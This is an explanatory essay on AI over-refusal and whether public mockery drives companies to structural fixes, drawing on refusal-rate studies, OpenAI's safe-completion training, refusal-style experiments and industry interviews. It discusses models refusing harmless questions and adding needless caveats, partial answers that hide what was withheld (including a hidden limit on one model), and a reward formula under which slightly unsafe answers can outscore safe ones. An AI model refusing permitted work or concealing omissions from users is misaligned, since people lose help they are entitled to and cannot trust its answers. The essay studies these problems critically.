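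Refusal rates would probably have fallen even without the jokes. Developers compete for users, who can switch to a model that answers more of their questions. Newer models are also better at understanding context, and researchers have found training methods that cause fewer false refusals. Ridicule, competition and technical progress would each be expected to lower the rate, so we can't tell from the fall alone how much each contributed.

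Researchers could partly distinguish a fix for one mocked refusal from a more general repair by comparing questions whose refusals were mocked with equally simple ones whose refusals nobody noticed. If a new model answered the mocked question about killing a process but still refused to explain how to kill the lights, its developer had probably fixed only the mocked refusal. Similar improvement on both would suggest a more general repair, although ridicule could still have prompted the company to attempt it.

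### Changing what training rewards

To stop models from refusing harmless questions in general, developers need to know why they refuse. In 2023, Lambert described a popular theory that Meta had trained Llama 2 for too long against reward models, which score answers during training. Reward models agreed with people's choices only about 65% to 75% of the time, so a model trained on their scores for too long would also learn their mistakes.

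Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, identified another cause in the training examples. They noticed that most example refusals begin with a stock sentence such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", followed by a reason. They trained small open models on identical requests, with replies that contained either the stock sentence and the reason or only the reason.

Llama 3.1 8B fully answered 39% of XSTest's harmless questions after training on both the stock sentence and the reasons, and 71% after training on the reasons alone. Its compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% on one test and rose from 2% to 6% on another. When the reasons also named the specific act the user asked about, the model answered 80% of the harmless questions. The model seems to have learned from the stock sentence to associate alarming words with refusing. Kim and Kim got similar results with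 other small models, but large commercial models go through much more training, so the effect on them could differ.

OpenAI made a bigger change in August 2025 with safe completions, a form of training that judges whether the model's answer is safe instead of whether the model should have refused the question. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains that training a model to guess people's intentions had made it both unhelpful and easy to fool. For example, o3, an earlier OpenAI model, fully answered a technical question about setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance, but refused outright when the same question sounded more suspicious.

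OpenAI gives a reasoning model a request and the relevant safety policy. The model reasons about the policy and writes an answer. Another model checks the result, and OpenAI discards unsafe answers. It then trains a new model on the remaining reasoning and answers without showing it the policy, so the new model learns to apply the rules from memory. The examples teach it to answer fully when a request is harmless, to give only general information when details could be dangerous, and to decline and suggest alternatives when it can't safely help.

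In the second stage, reinforcement learning, reward models give each answer a helpfulness score *h* and a safety score *s*, both between 0 and 1. The reward is *r* = *h* × *s*. An answer can earn a high helpfulness score by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal well and offering useful alternatives. The table uses invented scores for a request that could be dangerous to answer in full detail.

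| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete dangerous instructions | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| General explanation and safe alternatives | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Explanation with some borderline detail | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |

Training now favours a useful safe answer over a bare refusal. However, multiplying the safety and helpfulness scores can reward a slightly unsafe answer more than a perfectly safe one if the unsafe answer is helpful enough, as the last row shows. An answer with safety *s* beats a perfectly safe answer with helpfulness *h*<sub>0</sub> whenever its own helpfulness exceeds *h*<sub>0</sub>/*s*. OpenAI can reduce this risk by giving borderline answers lower safety scores.

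To test the method, OpenAI trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training and compared them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion version gave safer answers when the user's intent was unclear, and was about as safe as the other version on clearly harmless or malicious requests. It did slightly worse on malicious requests for help with crimes, though OpenAI thinks the additional failures were probably less serious.

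Human reviewers reached similar conclusions after comparing the two versions' answers to 2,000 prompts. They rated 90% of the safe-completion version's answers as safe, against 87% for the version trained to refuse. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other answer more helpful in 30%.

OpenAI also compared GPT-5 Thinking, which used safe completions, with o3. GPT-5 Thinking's safety rate was 9 percentage points higher for ambiguous requests and 10 points higher for malicious ones. On 620 prompts related to dangerous biology, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. But GPT-5 was a more capable model with different training data, so the experiment with matched versions is better evidence for safe completions.

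Safe completions are a structural fix, because they change what training rewards, but they may do less about the refusals that people laugh at. In the matched experiment, they raised helpfulness by more than a point on a four-point scale for malicious requests, but only slightly for harmless ones. Most of the gain thus came from replacing curt refusals with useful ones where the model was right to hold something back. OpenAI tended to label ambiguous requests as malicious, so some of the people who made the requests labelled malicious may have had good reasons for asking.

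### The refusals people mind least

People's reactions depend heavily on how a model refuses. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) recruited 480 people in the United States and had each put two questions to each of four chatbots, which produced 3,840 sets of ratings. The questions sounded neutral, but each came with an assigned motive. For example, the motive for requesting classic jokes might be to compile a light-hearted book or to offend a particular group.

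The chatbots fully answered one question in each pair and refused the other in one of four ways. They refused without explanation, gave a reason, suggested a related topic, or gave a partial answer with general information but no usable details. They refused the malicious questions for some participants and the harmless ones for others.

Of the refusal styles, partial answers annoyed people least, reducing satisfaction, perceived helpfulness and willingness to use the chatbot again by less than half as much as bare refusals did. The assigned motive had a negligible effect on ratings overall, though participants assigned a malicious motive reacted worse to refusals than those assigned a harmless one. Both groups liked full answers best, so a company that tried only to reduce annoyance would help people with bad intentions.

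Zheng and colleagues removed harmful content from every answer before anyone saw it, so they couldn't determine which refusal is safest. Each exchange also ended after one reply, whereas a real user could keep asking for the missing details. Participants were pretending to have bad intentions, and some may not have stayed in character.

The researchers also designed the partial answers to seem cooperative without showing that anything was missing, which would be hard to defend in a real product. Some participants may have been less annoyed because they didn't realise that the chatbot had refused. Anthropic's hidden limit on Fable 5 worked in a similar way, and developers were furious when they learned of it. Safe completions can also withhold details, but in OpenAI's published example, GPT-5's reply states which details it won't give and why.

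Even if users prefer partial answers, developers may not train models to give them. Zheng and colleagues found that nine language models used them less than other kinds of refusal, and that reward models often ranked them last. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research on explanations and safer alternatives, and proposes a way to make refusals more constructive without changing which requests a model refuses.

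Explanations can also annoy users. Anthropic noticed that Claude Opus 4.8 tended to over-elaborate its refusals. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.3 Instant, it showed how the previous model had handled a question about long-distance archery. GPT-5.2 Instant began by explaining at length that it couldn't help anyone hit a real target, but then gave the standard formulas for a projectile's range and flight time, so it is hard to see whom the caution protected. GPT-5.3 Instant asked about the bow and arrow and started on the calculation.

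## What people inside the companies say

Refusal rates can show that a model has changed, but not why its developer changed it. The only direct evidence of motive comes from people who took part in such decisions or watched colleagues make them.

These accounts have weaknesses. Executives like to present an old embarrassment as a lesson learned, and former employees may have grievances. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that staff may censor themselves for fear of breaching confidentiality agreements. Many studies also rely on "champions" of responsible AI (the industry's term for work on fairness, privacy, transparency and safety). *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) points out that what helps these champions may not work for less motivated colleagues.

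Hindsight can also distort insiders' accounts. In 2019, OpenAI at first withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2, saying that people might misuse it. Some critics called the danger overblown, and others suspected a publicity stunt. OpenAI released the full model months later. According to Fortune (2025), the company's former policy lead, Miles Brundage, later accused it of rewriting its safety history. Insiders who disagree about what the cautious release meant are unlikely to agree on how much the ridicule mattered.

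Evidence from the companies that build the most advanced models is especially thin. *Whose Safety?* (2026) examined 2,182 AI safety papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that only about 1% studied people. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) includes interviews with seven researchers at such companies and several who had left, but the interviews were mainly about automating AI research, not public criticism. The studies that cover bad press draw on a much wider range of employers, including banks and manufacturers.

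### Acting on complaints

For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2018), Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues interviewed 35 people from 25 product teams at 10 companies, then surveyed 267 others in the industry. They asked how teams dealt with products that worked worse for some groups of people. Interviewees often said their teams discovered serious problems only through customer complaints or bad press. One engineer said you find out "if someone raises hell online". Teams looked for security risks in advance but tended to check for unfairness only after somebody complained.

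The researchers recruited some interviewees by contacting teams whose products had already received bad press, and those teams were likely to mention it. Other people declined to take part, in some cases because they feared that their company's name would leak to journalists. The survey is less subject to bias from recruiting teams with bad press. About half of its respondents said it was very or extremely accurate that their teams often found serious problems only after release, though a team can find such problems without any public ridicule.

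Several teams preferred many small "band-aid" fixes to repairing the cause. One team's image-captioning software often labelled female doctors as nurses. The team traced the error to imbalances in its training data, but resolved it by replacing both labels with "healthcare professional". One technical reason for such patches was that changing the model or its data could unexpectedly make the product worse for other users. But blocking particular answers was sometimes unfair to another group.

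In the survey, 21% of respondents said their teams had tried to fix a fairness problem. Of those respondents, 73% said they had tried collecting more training data. The survey did not establish whether public criticism had prompted these efforts.

Interviewees also struggled to tell whether a complaint was a one-off or a sign of a wider fault. A manager working on translation software said a hundred examples of a problem would make it much easier to persuade colleagues to fix it. Viral mockery can supply those examples, because people who see one absurd answer often try to produce their own.

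### Bad press as an argument

Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019 for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020). Interviewees most commonly said that their organisations acted only under outside pressure, especially after "catastrophic media attention". Some used the threat of exposure in meetings, asking what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a problem. One person took screenshots of bad outputs and sent them to influential colleagues.

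These people used the same kind of material as online critics, but before the public had seen it. So embarrassment can influence a company even when no one outside knows about the fault. The interviews also include cases where internal warnings worked. In several organisations, managers created a full-time responsible AI team after volunteers investigated possible bias in models about to be released.

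Wang, Datta and Dickerson interviewed 16 people at 13 companies between July and September 2023 for *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization* (2024). All 16 mentioned fear of bad press as a major motive. Six said a list of other companies' public failures was useful, and one of them called this "the most effective thing". This supports Baron's suggestion that companies change their behaviour to avoid becoming the next target.

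However, Wang and colleagues studied what had persuaded companies in the past, so their interviews provide little evidence of how often bad press had failed to. Nearly all the participants also mentioned legal compliance. One explained that press coverage makes a lawsuit more likely, and that even a weak lawsuit can force a company to hand over embarrassing documents. An executive who fears a headline may therefore be worried about going to court as well as looking foolish.

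Commitment from company leaders is another possible explanation. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) combined interviews with a survey about product managers' use of generative AI. Where leaders were committed, product managers had 1.94 to 4.42 times the odds of adopting a responsible AI practice, depending on the practice. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.) If 20% of product managers without committed leaders adopted a practice, about 33% to 52% of those with committed leaders would. This association doesn't establish that leadership caused the difference, and leaders may have become committed after seeing a public failure.

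### Whether the work lasts

Work that begins after a scandal can depend on a few determined people. In Rakova and colleagues' study, 11 of the 26 interviewees did their responsible AI work as volunteers, outside their official jobs. Some had left their organisations within about a year of the interviews.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people working in the industry, published up to August 2025. In the early studies, developers typically tested for unfairness after a public incident or because a colleague insisted on it. Studies since 2023 more often describe routine tests and dedicated staff. Some companies keep internal databases of failures reported by users, which could turn a viral complaint into a permanent test.

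One of the reviewed studies interviewed the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023, so a change in the sample can't explain why they reported that the industry was taking AI ethics more seriously. But more than 120 of the 161 studies found that companies still gave responsible AI a lower priority than other AI development. Deng and colleagues also cite regulation, company policies and better tools as reasons for the progress, and only two of the studies included controlled experiments. The review is good evidence that the work has outlasted many individual scandals, but not that the scandals caused it to continue.

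### Microsoft after Tay

The clearest claim that a public failure led to a structural fix comes from Microsoft, which withdrew its abusive chatbot Tay in 2016. *Microsoft is upstaging Google in A.I. now* (Mollman, 2023) reports that Kevin Scott, the company's chief technology officer, later called the failure "one of the catalyzing events" for its work on responsible AI.

IT Pro's *Can Microsoft's new approach to AI erase the memory of Tay?* reports that three months after Tay, chief executive Satya Nadella published an article arguing for strict safeguards in AI development. In 2017 Microsoft set up the Aether Committee, which brought together engineers, researchers and sales staff but could only give advice. In 2018 it added an Office of Responsible AI to enforce development policies. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, writes in *Aether Committee Microsoft* that reviews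 under the new system led the company to decline or limit some risky deals with customers.

These were changes to governance, so they count as a structural fix if they addressed what had gone wrong with Tay. The evidence that Tay caused them is weaker. Scott spoke almost seven years later, in the week Microsoft launched a version of Bing built on OpenAI's technology, and he had an obvious interest in showing that the company was ready. Natasha Crampton, who ran the Office of Responsible AI, described its work to IT Pro, but the journalist, not Crampton, linked it to Tay. Tay's posts were also hateful, so the company faced anger as well as jokes.

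Most of Microsoft's new policies were still in a pilot phase when Crampton spoke to IT Pro, and she expected to introduce them across the company in 2021. This slow pace suggests that Microsoft wasn't just trying to stop the ridicule, and that people inside a company can still find a failure useful long after the public has lost interest.

It doesn't guarantee that the resulting work is secure. In March 2023, a month after Scott's interview, Fortune (2023) reported layoffs in Microsoft's ethics and society team, which had helped product teams apply the company's AI principles. Microsoft said its product teams now had their own people responsible for this. The article also described concern that Microsoft had released the Bing chatbot too early, with inadequate safeguards.

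Staff at newer AI companies have given less complete accounts. OpenAI said it overlooked testers' doubts when it released the flattering version of GPT-4o, but didn't say how much the jokes contributed to its new release rules. Anthropic's apology for Fable 5's hidden limit also doesn't separate the effect of mockery from that of expert criticism.

### When criticism makes staff defensive

When Meta withdrew its AI model Galactica in 2022, Yann LeCun, then the company's chief AI scientist, blamed the critics, although the model did invent facts. In a post quoted by Stuff, he complained that people could no longer "have some fun by casually misusing it", and added "Happy?".

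A year later, Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice president of AI research, told VentureBeat that there had been "a lot of good lessons learned", but she also defended Galactica as a good model that people still asked for. Two weeks after Galactica's launch, OpenAI had released ChatGPT, which became enormously popular even though it also invented facts, a weakness OpenAI had warned users about. Meta's staff could reasonably conclude that they had been punished as much for how they presented the model as for its errors, which would give them little reason to fix the underlying fault.

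Fear of ridicule can also make companies hide good work. In Wang and colleagues' study, a participant from a social media company said the company was working on responsible AI but was too scared to talk about it or do anything that would make the work visible. The company expected critics to attack whatever it did. This suggests that ridicule doesn't always favour quick patches, though one interview can't show how common it is for companies to avoid visible changes.

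Companies may also hold back unflattering research. Windows Central reports that at least two researchers, including Tom Cunningham, who studied the economic effects of AI, left OpenAI because they thought the company was too guarded about findings that made its technology look bad. Their complaint suggests that a company worried about its image may publish less, but it is weak evidence about ridicule because the researchers were not describing a response to mockery.

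### Leverage or diversion

People who see embarrassment as useful argue that it wins resources that internal warnings did not. Staff might need it because, as *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) reports, ethics workers often lacked formal authority and had to rely on persuasion, at considerable risk to their careers. An outside failure gives them an argument that managers already understand. The strongest evidence for this view is that interviewees at many companies describe using bad press this way.

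The opposing view is that embarrassment makes companies rank risks by how bad they would look in a screenshot. Holstein and colleagues found complaint-driven testing, which fits this view. So do studies in Deng and colleagues' review where people warned that appeals to profit and reputation produced superficial compliance, and where companies adopted fairness tools mainly for public relations. A participant from a large manufacturer in Wang and colleagues' study found it easier to get support for work on fairness and privacy than on accountability and effects on workers. However, the participant attributed the difference to how familiar the issues were, not how embarrassing.

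Both sides can be right about the same company. Suppose a team spends 100 hours a week on safety, half on faults that outsiders can easily see and half on hidden ones. After a scandal, managers increase the total to 150 hours, but 80% now goes to the visible faults, so the time spent on hidden faults falls from 50 hours to 30. At that split, the total would have to exceed 250 hours before hidden faults got more time than they did before the scandal.

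Researchers would need records of how companies divided their staff and money before and after an outcry to settle the dispute. The interviews don't provide these. They also deal mostly with biased products, whose faults outsiders can often demonstrate. Diverting staff and money would matter more if it took them from work on hidden risks, such as help with biological weapons.

The studies also focus on people who wanted more safeguards. Colleagues who thought a safeguard was too strict could use mockery in the same way, by bringing screenshots of silly refusals to a meeting. That would give them leverage too. The safeguard might then become more accurate or only weaker, depending on whether anyone in the meeting could also say what it had stopped.
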